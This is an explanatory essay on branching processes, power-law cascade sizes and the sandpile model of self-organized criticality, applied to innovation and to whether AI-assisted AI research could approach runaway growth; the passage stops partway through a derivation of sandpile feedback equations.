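# Near-Critical Cascades, Power-Law Bursts and Self-Organized Criticality in Innovation

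## Cascades, critical points and the question about innovation

An innovation cascade is a chain of inventions or ideas in which earlier ones make later ones possible. Some chains stop at once, and others go on for decades. Physicists use the same mathematics to describe nuclear chain reactions and avalanches, and several researchers have applied it to science and technology. They propose that research is near a critical point, the boundary between a state where every cascade dies out and one where some cascades grow without end. Cascades of all sizes occur near that boundary.

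The transformer, a neural network design from 2017, is a recent example of one invention leading to others. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, traces modern chatbots to the transformer and dates its maturity to 2022. Engineers have since used the same language models to build coding assistants and research agents, which people now use to make other things. Other network designs from the same years led to few further inventions.

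### Cascades and the branching number

A cascade, which some authors call an avalanche, consists of a starting event and all the events that descend from it. An event may be a paper, a patent, an invention or an improvement to a machine. The starting event is a seed if no earlier event in the system triggered it. The size of the cascade is the number of events in it, including the seed. If a seed invention leads directly to two others, one of those leads to three more, and no others follow, the cascade has size six.

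Real inventions often have several parents. Recombination, the making of new ideas by combining existing ones, can place an invention in more than one cascade, so anyone who counts cascades has to decide where it belongs. One event triggers another if the second would not have happened, or would have happened much later, without the first. No archive records this directly, so researchers have to infer it from traces such as citations.

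Whether a cascade is likely to die or grow depends on the branching number *m*, the average number of further events that one event directly triggers. Chu and Adami (1998), in *Critical and Near-Critical Branching Processes*, use *m* for replicating organisms, families within orders of fossil animals, and avalanches in a model sandpile. A system is subcritical when *m* is below 1, critical when *m* equals 1, and supercritical when *m* is above 1. In a subcritical system, each generation of events is on average smaller than the one before it, and every cascade ends. In a supercritical system, generations grow on average, and some cascades never end, although many still die early by chance.

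Small differences in *m* compound over generations. Starting from one seed, a system with *m* = 0.9 has on average about 0.005 events in the fiftieth generation, while a system with *m* = 1.1 has about 117. When *m* is exactly 1, the average stays at one event per generation, but individual cascades vary widely and have no typical size. Suppose every event triggers either two further events or none, with equal chances. Half of all cascades then consist of the seed alone, while a very few last for hundreds of generations. A system is near-critical when *m* is so close to 1 that its cascade sizes spread in this way over several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

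Nuclear engineers call the same quantity the multiplication factor, and epidemiologists call it the reproduction number. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that adding a little uranium moves the multiplication factor smoothly from just below one to just above it, while each fission works as it did before. By analogy, a research system could pass the critical point without any change in how a single invention looks.

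Turing (1950), discussing whether a machine can do more than its makers tell it to, compared an idea entering a mind to a neutron entering a nuclear reactor. In a reactor below critical size, the disturbance dies away. Turing thought most human minds were subcritical, producing on average less than one idea for each idea received. He thought a smallish proportion were supercritical, so that one idea might lead to a whole theory of "secondary, tertiary and more remote ideas". He then asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?" He offered no evidence for the comparison and said the passage was not a convincing argument.

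### Heavy tails, power laws and lognormals

Cascade sizes near a critical point have an unusual distribution, quite unlike that of human height. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* (Newman) gives the heights of the tallest and shortest adult men on record as 272 and 57 centimetres, a ratio of 4.8. In the 2000 census, New York City had 8 million people and the smallest American town had 52, a ratio of at least 150,000. An average describes heights well, but it is of little use for town populations because so many people live in places several orders of magnitude larger than the mean, which *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) gives as 8,226 for American cities, towns and villages.

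Heights follow a bell curve, in which values become rarer at an accelerating rate the further they are from the mean. About one value in 740 lies more than three standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the mean, one in 32,000 more than four, and one in 3.5 million more than five. A distribution has a heavy tail if very large values are far more common than under a bell curve or an exponential, a curve that falls by the same proportion with each equal step in size.

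A power law is a kind of heavy tail in which the frequency of events of size *s* is proportional to *s* raised to a fixed negative exponent, so every tenfold increase in size makes events rarer by the same factor. Chu and Adami find that cascade sizes come close to a power law when *m* is near 1, with an exponent of −3/2 at the critical point, and that the distribution becomes closer to an exponential as *m* moves away from 1.

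The lognormal is the rival that causes most trouble. It is a skewed distribution whose logarithm is a bell curve, and it typically arises when many random factors multiply together, as when an investment earns a different return each year. Its tail can be heavy, but each tenfold increase in size costs more than the last. Take an exponential with a mean of 100, a power law with an exponent of 1.5, and a lognormal with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 in its natural logarithm. The number of times rarer a size becomes as it grows tenfold is then:

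| Size grows from | Exponential | Power law | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 1.1 | 32 | 13 |
| 10 to 100 | 2.5 | 32 | 24 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8,100 | 32 | 44 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | over 10^39 | 32 | 79 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | over 10^390 | 32 | 142 |

The exponential is easy to recognize, but the power law and the lognormal are harder to tell apart. Between sizes 10 and 1,000, the power law falls about 1,000-fold and the lognormal about 1,050-fold, a difference that would be hard to detect with data from that range alone. Between 1,000 and 100,000, the power law falls by another factor of 1,000 and the lognormal by about 11,000, but events that large are the rarest in any record. Newman estimates that the product of 100 random factors, each typically varying by a factor of about 2.7, looks much like a power law unless the data span more than four orders of magnitude.

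Even a true power law seldom holds over the whole range of the data. Clauset and colleagues note that it usually applies only above some minimum size. There is also an upper cutoff, beyond which the distribution falls much faster than the power law. A forest fire cannot burn more trees than the forest has, and a cascade of inventions cannot contain more inventions than people have made.

### Three claims about innovation

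Because a critical point is a single value, a system whose settings are unrelated to it would reach it only by coincidence. Self-organized criticality is the claim that some systems reach their critical point unaided and stay there. Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed it in 1987, using a model sandpile as their example. They wrote that such systems "naturally evolve into self-organized critical structures of states which are barely stable" (quoted in *Power Laws Associated with Self-Organized Criticality*, 2025). Newman explains the idea with a model forest. Trees sprout at random, one at a time, and lightning occasionally burns a tree and every tree connected to it. While the forest is sparse, fires stay small and the forest grows denser. Once connected trees stretch from one side to the other, a single strike can clear a huge area and make the forest sparse again. The density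 therefore hovers around the critical value without anyone adjusting it. The slow growth is the drive, the input that loads the system, and the burning is the dissipation, the loss that ends its cascades.

People who apply these ideas to science and technology may be making any of three claims, each stronger than the last. The weakest is that innovation sizes are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few papers, patents or inventions are far larger than the rest by some measure. This describes a distribution and doesn't imply any particular mechanism. The citations to a paper, the value of a patent and the performance gain from a new machine are all sizes of single events, whereas cascade theory concerns the number of events that descend from a seed. A single advance can therefore be very large even if the branching number is zero, so that no advance triggers another.

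A stronger claim is that innovation is near-critical, meaning that each advance directly triggers, on average, very nearly one more. If so, cascade sizes will have a heavy tail, at least up to the cutoff. But a heavy tail does not show that innovation is near-critical, because heavy tails have many causes. For instance, a much-cited paper is easier to find and so collects more citations. This rich-get-richer process needs no critical point, and Newman describes it as the most widely accepted explanation of how citations are distributed. According to *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality* (2015), researchers have sometimes concluded that natural systems were critical merely because they found power laws in the data.

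The strongest claim is that innovation tunes itself to the critical point. A nuclear reactor is critical but does not organize itself, because its operators hold the multiplication factor at 1 with control rods. For research to organize itself, some feedback would have to lower *m* whenever it rose above 1 and raise it whenever it fell below. For example, a rush of inventions might use up the easy follow-on ideas, as a fire uses up trees, and new instruments might slowly replenish them. Such feedback would still have to be demonstrated in actual research, and the shape of a size distribution cannot demonstrate it. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) calls the step from a power law to self-organized criticality "often unwarranted" for this reason.

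Researchers have nonetheless proposed self-organized criticality for several parts of the subject. *Self-organized criticality in evolutionary systems with local interaction* models technological change that comes in avalanches. *The mechanisms of self-organised criticality in social processes of knowledge creation* (2017) looks for it in how groups build knowledge, and *Discontinuities in Citation Relations among Journals* (2018) offers it as a model of scientific revolutions.

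### The question about AI

The question has some urgency for AI because AI systems now help with AI research. The statistician I. J. Good described the extreme case in 1965. He reasoned that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines, since designing machines is intellectual work, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Milder forms of this feedback loop already exist. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists AI systems that have found a faster way to multiply matrices, helped write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. It also allows for less extreme outcomes than Good's, in which the loop only speeds up progress by some multiple or the gains die out.

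The loop may already be having a measurable effect. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined the AI company Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Outsiders cannot easily check the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

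*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a reproduction number for AI development, which is above 1 when the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next and below 1 when they fade. A doubled pace of AI research does not show which side of this critical point the field is on. More money, people or computing power can bring fast progress while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 well before anyone notices an acceleration.

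If AI research is near-critical, it might advance in bursts, which are periods of unusually many or unusually large advances that end by themselves. Or it might enter runaway growth, which feeds itself until an outside limit, such as the supply of electricity or chips, stops it. Bursts would not prove that there is a critical point. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) describes clustered advances between long periods of stasis in AI and eight other fields, and explains them with a model that has no critical point.

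Whether AI assistance could cause runaway growth depends heavily on which claim about innovation is true. If sizes are merely heavy-tailed, we can't infer anything about runaway growth. If research is near-critical and nothing holds it there, a modest rise in *m* from AI assistance could push it past the critical point. If research tunes itself, feedback would push *m* back down, and the usual result would be a burst. How much could happen before that feedback took hold depends on the generation time, which is the time between an event and the events it directly triggers. With *m* at 1.1, activity doubles in a little over seven generations, or about seven years if a generation lasts a year and seven months if it lasts a month. Feedback that needs several years to act would be fast enough for year-long generations but far too slow for month-long ones.

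## What theory predicts about cascade sizes near the critical point

The standard model of a cascade is the branching process, in which each event directly triggers a random number of others, called its offspring. The number of offspring is drawn independently for each event from the same distribution, whose mean is the branching number *m*. Henry Watson analysed this model in the nineteenth century, with sons as the offspring, after Francis Galton asked why prominent English families died out. Corral and Font-Clos (2012), in *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes*, apply it to earthquakes and nuclear chain reactions.

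Research doesn't quite fit this model, because inventions differ in how likely they are to lead to others, often build on several earlier ones, and compete for the same researchers. But the model has an exact solution, which is a good approximation wherever the branches of a cascade seldom meet.

The Poisson distribution is a convenient choice for the number of offspring. It arises when an event has many separate chances to trigger others, each with a small probability. The probability of exactly *k* offspring is e^(−m) m^k / k!, and the variance equals the mean, *m*. At *m* = 1, the probability is 37% for no offspring, 37% for one, 18% for two and 8% for more than two. The figures below assume Poisson offspring unless another distribution is named.

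### An equation for cascade sizes

The derivation uses a generating function, which packs a whole probability distribution into one function. If p_k is the chance that an event has *k* offspring, the generating function of the offspring is

f(z) = p_0 + p_1 z + p_2 z² + …

Each power of *z* stands for a count, and its coefficient is the probability of that count. The function equals 1 at *z* = 1, because the probabilities add up to 1, and its slope there is *m*. Let G(z) be the same kind of function for cascade size, so that the coefficient of z^s is P(s), the probability that a cascade has *s* events.

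Generating functions are useful here because adding independent random numbers corresponds to multiplying their generating functions. Suppose the seed has *k* offspring. Each of them starts a cascade of its own, statistically identical to the whole, so together they contribute G(z) multiplied by itself *k* times. The seed adds one event, which is a factor of *z*. Weighting each case by p_k and summing gives

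G(z) = z f(G(z)).

Corral and Font-Clos credit this equation to David Hawkins and Stanislaw Ulam, who derived it at Los Alamos in 1944 while studying how neutrons multiply. In *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications*, Newman, Strogatz and Watts arrive at the same equation for the sizes of connected clusters in random networks.

The mean cascade size M can be found without solving the equation. Differentiating both sides at *z* = 1 gives M = 1 + *m*M, so M = 1/(1 − *m*). The 1 counts the seed event, and *m*M is the contribution of the cascades it starts, which number *m* on average and each have mean size M.

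A similar argument gives the variance V. Variation in the sizes of the cascades that the offspring start contributes mV, and variation in the number of offspring, whose variance is σ², contributes σ²M². So V = mV + σ²M², which gives V = σ²/(1 − m)³, or m/(1 − m)³ for Poisson offspring. At *m* = 0.9 the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 30. At *m* = 0.99 the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 995. The mean therefore becomes a poorer guide to the size of a particular cascade as *m* approaches 1.

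### Where the power law and the cutoff come from

The equation rarely has a simple solution for G, but it is easy to invert. Writing *w* for G(z) gives z = w/f(w), and Newman and colleagues use this inverse to find the shape of the tail. As *w* increases from zero, *z* rises to a maximum, z\*, and then falls. A smooth curve is close to a parabola near its maximum, so z\* − z is proportional to the square of the distance of *w* from its value there. Solving for *w* therefore gives a square root, √(z\* − z). At this point, called a square-root singularity, G is finite but its slope is infinite.

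The square root determines how fast the probabilities fall. When √(1 − x) is expanded in powers of *x*, each coefficient after the first is (s − 1/2)/(s + 1) times the one before it, where *s* is the power of the earlier term. For large *s*, each coefficient is therefore smaller than the last by a fraction of about 3/(2s), so the coefficients fall as s^(−3/2). When *m* = 1, the maximum lies at *z* = 1 and nothing else affects the tail, so P(s) is proportional to s^(−3/2).

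When *m* is below 1, the maximum lies beyond *z* = 1, and each further event multiplies the probability by an extra factor of 1/z\*. The tail then has the form

P(s) ∝ s^(−3/2) e^(−s/c), with c = 1/ln z\*,

where *c* is the cutoff. For Poisson offspring the maximum is at w = 1/m, which gives c = 1/(m − 1 − ln m). Close to the critical point this is nearly 2/(1 − m)². Halving the distance to the critical point therefore doubles the mean size but quadruples the cutoff.

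The exponent 3/2 holds for any offspring distribution with finite, nonzero variance σ², not just the Poisson, because it depends only on the curve being parabolic at its top. Corral and Font-Clos trace the general proof to a 1949 paper by Richard Otter. A different distribution changes the constant in front of the power law and moves the cutoff, which in general is near 2σ²/(1 − m)².

There is a second way to see where the 3/2 comes from. Work through a cascade one event at a time, keeping a queue of events whose offspring are still to be counted. Each step takes one event off the queue and adds its offspring, and the cascade ends when the queue is empty. Chu and Adami point out that the queue length is a random walk, and the size of the cascade is the time the walk takes to reach zero. A theorem in the lecture notes *Random Graphs and Complex Networks* makes this exact: P(s) is 1/s times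 the probability that *s* events have *s* − 1 offspring in total. At *m* = 1 that total follows roughly a bell curve centred on *s* with a width of √s, so it equals *s* − 1 with probability of about 1/√(2πs). Multiplying by 1/s gives s^(−3/2)/√(2π). For Poisson offspring the theorem gives the whole distribution:

P(s) = (ms)^(s−1) e^(−ms) / s!

These are the values it implies:

| *m* | Mean size | Standard deviation | Cutoff | Cascades above 1,000 | Cascades above 10,000 |
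|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 5 | practically none | practically none |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 190 | 0.001% | practically none |
| 0.99 | 100 | 995 | 20,000 | 1.7% | 0.17% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 32,000 | 2 million | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | none | 2.5% | 0.8% |

Most cascades are tiny even at the critical point, where 37% consist of the seed alone and about two-thirds have five events or fewer. The rare large ones contain much of the activity. At *m* = 0.99, the 0.17% of cascades that exceed 10,000 events contain about a third of all events. At *m* = 1, every cascade is finite but the mean size is infinite, so the average over a growing sample keeps rising as larger cascades turn up.

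The table also shows roughly how close to 1 *m* must be for cascades to be "near-critical". At *m* = 0.9, the power law holds over about two orders of magnitude, and at *m* = 0.5 there is hardly a power law at all. A research field would need an *m* of about 0.99 for its cascade sizes to follow a power law over four orders of magnitude.

A cutoff in real data can come from the system's finite size rather than from the branching number *m*. Kojima, Hosoda and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-size scaling and cutoff functions of critical avalanches under cubic saturation*, calculated how the distribution of cascade sizes falls off at the largest sizes in a model whose activity saturates. Even exactly at the critical point, the power law changes smoothly into an exponential tail at a scale set by the size of the system. The cutoff alone is therefore not enough to tell whether *m* is too low or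 the system is too small.

### When a few events have most of the offspring

The number of offspring may vary far more between inventions than the Poisson distribution allows. If the chance of having *k* offspring falls as a power law, k^(−γ), with γ between 2 and 3, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, and the top of the curve is no longer a parabola. *Sandpile on Scale-Free Networks* derives an exponent of γ/(γ − 1) for cascade sizes at the critical point, which is 1.67 when γ is 2.5. For γ of 3 or more, the exponent is again 3/2.

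A larger exponent means that big cascades are rarer, even though some events have enormous numbers of offspring. The average is still one offspring per event, so if a few events have thousands, most must have none, and more cascades end immediately.

The effect matters more below the critical point. *Sandpile Models on complex networks* (2026) compares networks with different offspring distributions while adding dissipation, which lowers *m*. Dissipation produces the usual exponential cutoff where the variance is finite. In the very unequal case, the power law remains, and strong dissipation changes its exponent to γ. A single event with a huge number of offspring can make a huge cascade by itself, so cascade sizes can follow a power law even when *m* is well below 1.

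### What sets the branching number

In the model *m* is simply given. Chu and Adami asked what determines it in populations of competing groups, and their answer is mostly a matter of bookkeeping. In a simulated population on a full grid, each viable organism leaves on average one viable daughter, since the total can't grow. Some daughters are mutants that found a new type, and only the rest add to their parent's type. The branching number within a type is therefore

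m = 1/(1 + R_c/R_p),

where R_p is the rate at which existing types grow and R_c is the rate at which new competitors appear. It is below 1 whenever new types keep arriving, and close to 1 when they are rare.

The formula's predicted distributions of group sizes fitted two simulated populations very well, one in which faithful copies and viable mutants were equally common (*m* = 0.5) and one in which faithful copies were twice as common (*m* = 0.67). The fit was looser for evolving, self-copying computer programs, because their mutation rates shifted during each run.

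For fossil marine animals, they treated families as events and orders as cascades. There were 0.115 orders per family, which gives an *m* of about 0.90. The predicted distribution of families per order matched the fossils without any fitted parameter, and the two did not differ significantly in a standard statistical test. This is good evidence for the shape of the distribution but weaker evidence for the value of *m*, which they calculated from the same fossils rather than by observing how often one family gave rise to another.

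Chu and Adami suggest that *m* is often near 1 in evolution because large jumps that found new groups are much harder than small ones. The same reasoning might apply to research with a fixed number of workers. If each project leads on average to one successor, and one successor in twenty opens a new field, the branching number *m* within a field is 0.95. It would be near 1 because most work continues existing work, and its value would depend on where someone draws the boundary of the field. With more researchers, or tools that let each of them do more, *m* could reach or exceed 1.

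Chu and Adami also varied how fast grains were dropped on a model sandpile, where they set off avalanches. In the usual simulation, each avalanche ends before the next grain falls. When grains were dropped faster, *m* fell and the distribution of avalanche sizes moved from a power law towards an exponential. A high rate of new seeds can therefore take a system away from its critical point, because new cascades compete with those already under way.

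### How cascades survive, and why runaways start slowly

The model also predicts how long cascades last. Let *q* be the chance that a cascade is still active *n* generations after its seed. For it to be active one generation later, at least one of the seed's offspring must have a line of descent that lasts *n* generations. At *m* = 1 the expected number of such lines is *q*, but the chance of having at least one is lower by about q²/2, because sometimes two survive. Each generation therefore adds about 1/2 to 1/q, so *q* is close to 2/n for large *n*. About 2% of critical cascades survive 100 generations and 0.2% survive 1,000.

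The few cascades that survive for many generations grow large. The average number of events per generation stays at one when ended cascades are counted, so those still active at generation 100 must average about 50 events in that generation. Their total size grows roughly as the square of their age, and a critical cascade that reaches 10,000 events has typically lasted a couple of hundred generations. If a generation of research takes a year, such a cascade would take centuries, and most fields where researchers might look for one have not existed that long.

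The chance η that a cascade eventually dies out is the smallest solution of f(η) = η. According to Corral and Font-Clos, Watson noticed that η = 1 always solves this equation and wrongly concluded that every family dies out, however many sons its men have. When *m* is above 1, the equation also has a smaller solution, which is the correct one.

Just above the critical point, the chance that a cascade runs away is about 2(m − 1)/σ². At *m* = 1.01 it is just under 2%, so about 98% of seeds still die out. With 50 seeds, the chance that at least one runs away is about 63%.

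Even then, an established runaway grows by only 1% per generation and doubles every 70 generations, which is 70 years if a generation lasts a year and about six years if it lasts a month. Early on, it is also hard to distinguish from an ordinary large cascade. Garcia-Millan, Font-Clos and Corral (2014), in *Finite-size scaling of survival probability in branching processes*, derived a single smooth curve for the chance of surviving a fixed number of generations just below, at and just above the critical point. The boundary between dying out and running away becomes sharp only in the limit of unlimited time. For 100 generations, the chance of survival is about 1% at *m* = 0.99, 2% at *m* = 1 and 3% at *m* = 1.01. The cascades that survive have on average about 30, 50 and 90 events, respectively, in the hundredth generation.

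### Duality, or why finished cascades hide which side a system is on

The resemblance between *m* = 0.99 and *m* = 1.01 goes deeper than the early stages. For Poisson offspring, the formula for cascade sizes can be rearranged as

P(s) = (1/m) × (s^(s−1)/s!) × (m e^(−m))^s.

Apart from a factor 1/m that is the same for every size, the branching number *m* enters the size distribution only through m e^(−m). This quantity rises until *m* = 1 and then falls, so every branching number above 1 has a partner below 1 that gives the same value. The partner of 1.01 is 0.9901. Among cascades that end, these two systems have exactly the same distribution of sizes, with a mean of about 100 and a cutoff of about 20,000. Partners farther from 1 are less symmetrical around it, with 1.1 paired with 0.906 and 1.5 with 0.626.

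This is known as duality, and it applies to more than sizes. The theorem in *Random Graphs and Complex Networks* shows that supercritical cascades that die out have the same distribution of entire family trees as cascades from the subcritical partner. One therefore could not tell which side of the critical point a system was on, even from a complete record of which event triggered which in thousands of completed cascades.

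*Supercritical general branching processes conditioned on extinction are subcritical* (2007) proves the result for a much wider class of processes than those with Poisson offspring, including some in which events have lifetimes and come in different types. *Inverting the operation of conditioning a branching process on extinction* (2024) shows conversely that, under mild conditions, a subcritical process has a supercritical partner. It may have several, in which case finished cascades fit more than one supercritical process equally well.

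Estimates of *m* based only on finished cascades in a record of inventions will always be below 1, even if the true value is higher. Every event in a finished cascade except the seed is the offspring of another, so a cascade of *s* events contains *s* − 1 offspring, an average of less than 1 per event. A researcher who studied only finished cascades from a system with *m* = 1.01 would measure 0.99, and more data of the same kind would not correct the error.

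To tell the two apart, researchers have to include cascades that are still going. One way is to follow a batch of seeds and count their descendants in each generation. Starting from 1,000 seeds, the twentieth generation would contain on average about 1,220 events at *m* = 1.01 and 820 at *m* = 0.99. Chance would typically shift the first count by about 160 and the second by about 120, so the difference would usually be visible, though not conclusive. With 50 seeds, the random variation would be larger than the difference.

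### When bursts are visible in the total

A near-critical system produces some very large cascades, but people usually observe the combined output of many cascades. Whether a large one stands out depends on how many others there are.

Suppose *N* independent seeds start cascades with *m* below 1. The mean total is N/(1 − m). The variances add, so the standard deviation of the total is √(Nm/(1 − m)³). Dividing the second by the first gives the relative fluctuation:

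√( m / ((1 − m)N) ).

At *m* = 0.99, the total number of events typically fluctuates by 31% of its mean with 1,000 seeds and by 3% with 100,000. With 1,000 seeds, the mean total is 100,000 events and one or two cascades are expected to exceed 10,000, so the total depends noticeably on whether there are none, one or three of them. With 100,000 seeds, around 170 cascades exceed that size and their effects largely average out, although the individual cascades are no less extreme.

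Averaging works less well very close to the critical point. *Super-linear scaling of offsprings at criticality in branching processes* (Saichev and Sornette, 2013) shows that the typical total there grows as the square of the number of seeds, so ten times as many seeds typically produce a hundred times as many events. At *m* = 1, the chance that a cascade exceeds size *s* falls as 1/√s, so the largest of *N* cascades is around N² in size, and it and a few others make up most of the total. The total grows in proportion to the number of seeds again once that number is well above 1/(1 − m), which is 100 when *m* is 0.99. For that value of *m*, Saichev and Sornette's result implies that a few cascades dominate the output when there are fewer than about 100 seeds, and that the output is fairly smooth when there are far more.

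The fluctuation formula covers every descendant of the *N* seeds, however late it arrives. Yearly or monthly records instead cover the events of all cascades in one short period, and these fluctuate differently. If seeds arrive at random at an average rate of *r* per generation, the mean activity is r/(1 − m) events per generation. Its variance V satisfies V = m²V + r/(1 − m), so the relative fluctuation is 1/√((1 + m)r). At *m* = 0.99 and ten seeds per generation, activity averages 1,000 events per generation and typically departs from that average by 22%, compared with 2% at 1,000 seeds per generation.

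Both the high and the low spells would last around 100 generations. An observer with a record of 30 or 40 generations could easily mistake such a burst for a steady trend.

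## The sandpile model and how a system can tune itself to criticality

A branching process is critical only if someone sets its branching number *m* to exactly 1. Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1987), in *Self-Organized Criticality*, described a model that reaches criticality without such tuning. They wanted to explain flicker noise, an irregular fluctuation on both slow and fast time scales that occurs in starlight, electrical resistors and the flow of the Nile. Their explanation did not hold up well, because later studies found that the model's fluctuations have a different spectrum from flicker noise, according to Turcotte (1999) in *Self-organized criticality*. The model's avalanches proved more interesting, and it became the standard example of self-organized criticality.

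### The rules of the pile

The model is a square grid in which every site holds a whole number of grains. Its most common form has four rules:

1. Drop one grain on a site chosen at random.
2. Any site with four or more grains topples. It loses four grains, and each of its four neighbours gains one.
3. A site on the edge has fewer than four neighbours, so some of the grains it sheds fall off the grid.
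4. Topplings continue until no site has more than three grains. Only then does the next grain fall.

Each toppling is an event, and the size of an avalanche is its number of topplings. Many grains cause no avalanche because they land on sites that have room for them.

Bak and colleagues treated the number at each site as the local slope of the pile rather than the height of a stack. In 1987 they began with a pile far too steep to stand, let it collapse, and then disturbed one site at a time. In *Self-organized criticality* (1988), Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld also built the slope up from a flat surface, one unit at a time. On a 50 by 50 grid, the two methods gave indistinguishable distributions of avalanche sizes, both close to a power law over about two orders of magnitude. The pile therefore reaches the same state whether it starts too steep or flat.

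### One avalanche, step by step

Take a grid of three by three sites with three grains on each, 27 in all, and drop one more on the centre. If all the overloaded sites topple together in each round, the avalanche goes as follows:

| | Centre | Each side | Each corner | Topplings | Grains lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the drop | 4 | 3 | 3 | – | – |
| After round 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After round 2 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
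| After round 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 8 |

In the second round, each side site sends one grain over the edge, one back to the centre and one to each of the two nearest corners. In the third, each corner sends two grains over the edge and one to each of two sides, while the centre topples again. The avalanche has ten topplings and sheds 12 of the 28 grains. Turcotte notes that Deepak Dhar proved in 1990 that the order of the topplings does not affect the final arrangement.

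The centre needed a grain from each of its four neighbours to topple a second time, so that second toppling has four parents, much as an invention may combine several earlier ones.

The avalanche also changes the effect of the next grain. Before the avalanche, a grain dropped anywhere would have made all nine sites topple. Afterwards, a grain on one of the four sides causes a single toppling, and a grain on the centre or a corner causes none.

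### The feedback that holds the pile at the critical point

Each drop slightly raises the load, which is the average number of grains per site. Sand leaves only at the edges, so a small avalanche in the interior rearranges grains without losing any. As the load rises, more sites have three grains and are ready to topple, so each toppling triggers more new ones and *m* increases. Avalanches then grow until some reach the edges and shed many grains, which lowers both the load and *m*.

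On a large grid the load settles at about 2.125 grains per site. *Feedback mechanisms for self-organization to the edge of a phase transition* (Buendía, di Santo and colleagues, 2020) explains how physicists check that this is a critical point. They close the edges and stop dropping grains, so that the load stays fixed. Topplings eventually stop if the load is below a critical value and continue forever if it is above. In the original model, the open pile settles at a load that differs from this critical value in the fourth decimal place. In versions where grains move in random directions when a site topples, simulations show no difference.

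The feedback also works on an altered grid. When Bak and colleagues removed up to a quarter of the links between neighbouring sites, avalanche sizes still followed a power law. The sand had fewer routes to take, so the pile became steeper until it was critical again.

The path of a single grain also shows why the pile must be near-critical. The grain wanders from site to site until it falls off an edge, which takes a number of steps that grows as the square of the grid's width. Every step requires a toppling, so the average avalanche must grow at the same rate. A dropped grain triggers on average about 95 topplings on a 50-by-50 grid and about 370 on a 100-by-100 grid, counting the drops that trigger none. Since the mean cascade size is 1/(1 − *m*), *m* must get closer to 1 as the grid grows.

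Bonachela and Muñoz (2009), in *Self-organization without conservation*, warn that this common argument is incomplete. It determines the average slide size but not the distribution of sizes. A pile could shed its sand by staying quiet for a long time and then collapsing in one enormous slide, as many real sandpiles do.

### From sandpile to branching process

Alstrøm suggested in 1988 that a critical branching process could describe sandpile avalanches. Zapperi, Lauritsen and Stanley, in *Self-Organized Branching Processes*, noted a paradox in this and similar proposals, which set *m* to its critical value by hand even though a sandpile is supposed to reach that value by itself.

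They solved this by keeping track of the sand. They used a simpler pile in which each site is either empty or holds one grain. Adding a second grain makes a full site topple, and both grains move to other sites chosen at random. In the mean-field version, each site has so many possible neighbours that an avalanche never reaches the same site twice. Each of the two grains therefore causes another toppling with probability *p*, the fraction of sites that are full, and the branching number is *m* = 2*p*.

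To represent the edges, they let an avalanche run for at most *n* generations and counted any grains still moving at that point as lost. The average loss is m^n grains per drop. Each drop adds one grain, so in a system of *N* sites the fraction of full sites changes on average by

(1 − m^n)/N.

If *m* is below 1, the loss is less than one grain and the system fills up. If *m* is above 1, the system loses more than it gains. For *n* = 10, the average loss is 0.35 grains at *m* = 0.9 and 2.6 grains at *m* = 1.1. Gains and losses balance only at *m* = 1, where the avalanche sizes follow the s^(−3/2) law of an ordinary critical branching process.

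The balance is never perfect because avalanches vary so much. In the simulations of Zapperi and colleagues, the variance of *p* was about 0.26/N. With the 2,047 sites that ten generations allow, *m* would typically be within about 0.02 of 1, and with two million sites, within about 0.0007.

### Why the two-dimensional pile has a different exponent

On a flat grid, avalanches do return to sites they have visited. Many of those sites have just emptied, and others receive grains from several directions at once. Chu and Adami say that such avalanches interfere with themselves, which makes the exponent smaller than 3/2.

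The wandering grain helps explain why the exponent is smaller than 3/2. On a grid *L* sites wide, the average avalanche size has to grow as L². If the exponent were 3/2, the average would grow as the square root of the largest avalanche size, so the largest avalanches would have to grow as L⁴. Each of the L² sites would then topple around L² times in a single avalanche. Large avalanches in two dimensions are much smaller than that, so they have to be more common to produce the same average, and the power law must fall less steeply.

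Bak and colleagues used small grids to estimate exponents of 0.98 in two dimensions and 1.35 in three. The original two-dimensional model may have no exact exponent. Buendía and colleagues report that its avalanches do not follow a single clean power law as the grid grows, because its fixed toppling rule makes the pile depend too much on its past states. Piles with random toppling follow a power law more cleanly. *Self-Organized Bistability Associated with First-Order Phase Transitions* (di Santo, Burioni and colleagues, 2016) gives an exponent of about 1.26 for one of these piles in two dimensions, which implies that its largest avalanches grow as about L^2.7. According to Bonachela and Muñoz, the branching result begins to apply in four dimensions.

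The exponent therefore depends on how often the branches of a cascade meet. If lines of research frequently merge, innovation could be critical and still have an exponent other than 3/2.

### Slow drive and thresholds

Sandpiles tune themselves only under certain conditions. One is that the drive is far slower than the avalanches. Buendía and colleagues show why with two equations for the load *E* and the activity ρ, the share of sites that are toppling:

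dρ/dt = (a + ωE)ρ − bρ²

dE/dt = h − ερ

In the first equation, activity grows when the load exceeds a critical value, E_c = −a/ω, and the last term limits that growth. In the second, the drive *h* adds to the load, and activity removes some of it at a rate ε. Setting both rates of change to zero gives the state in which the system settles:

ρ = h/ε and E = E_c + (b/ω)(h/ε).

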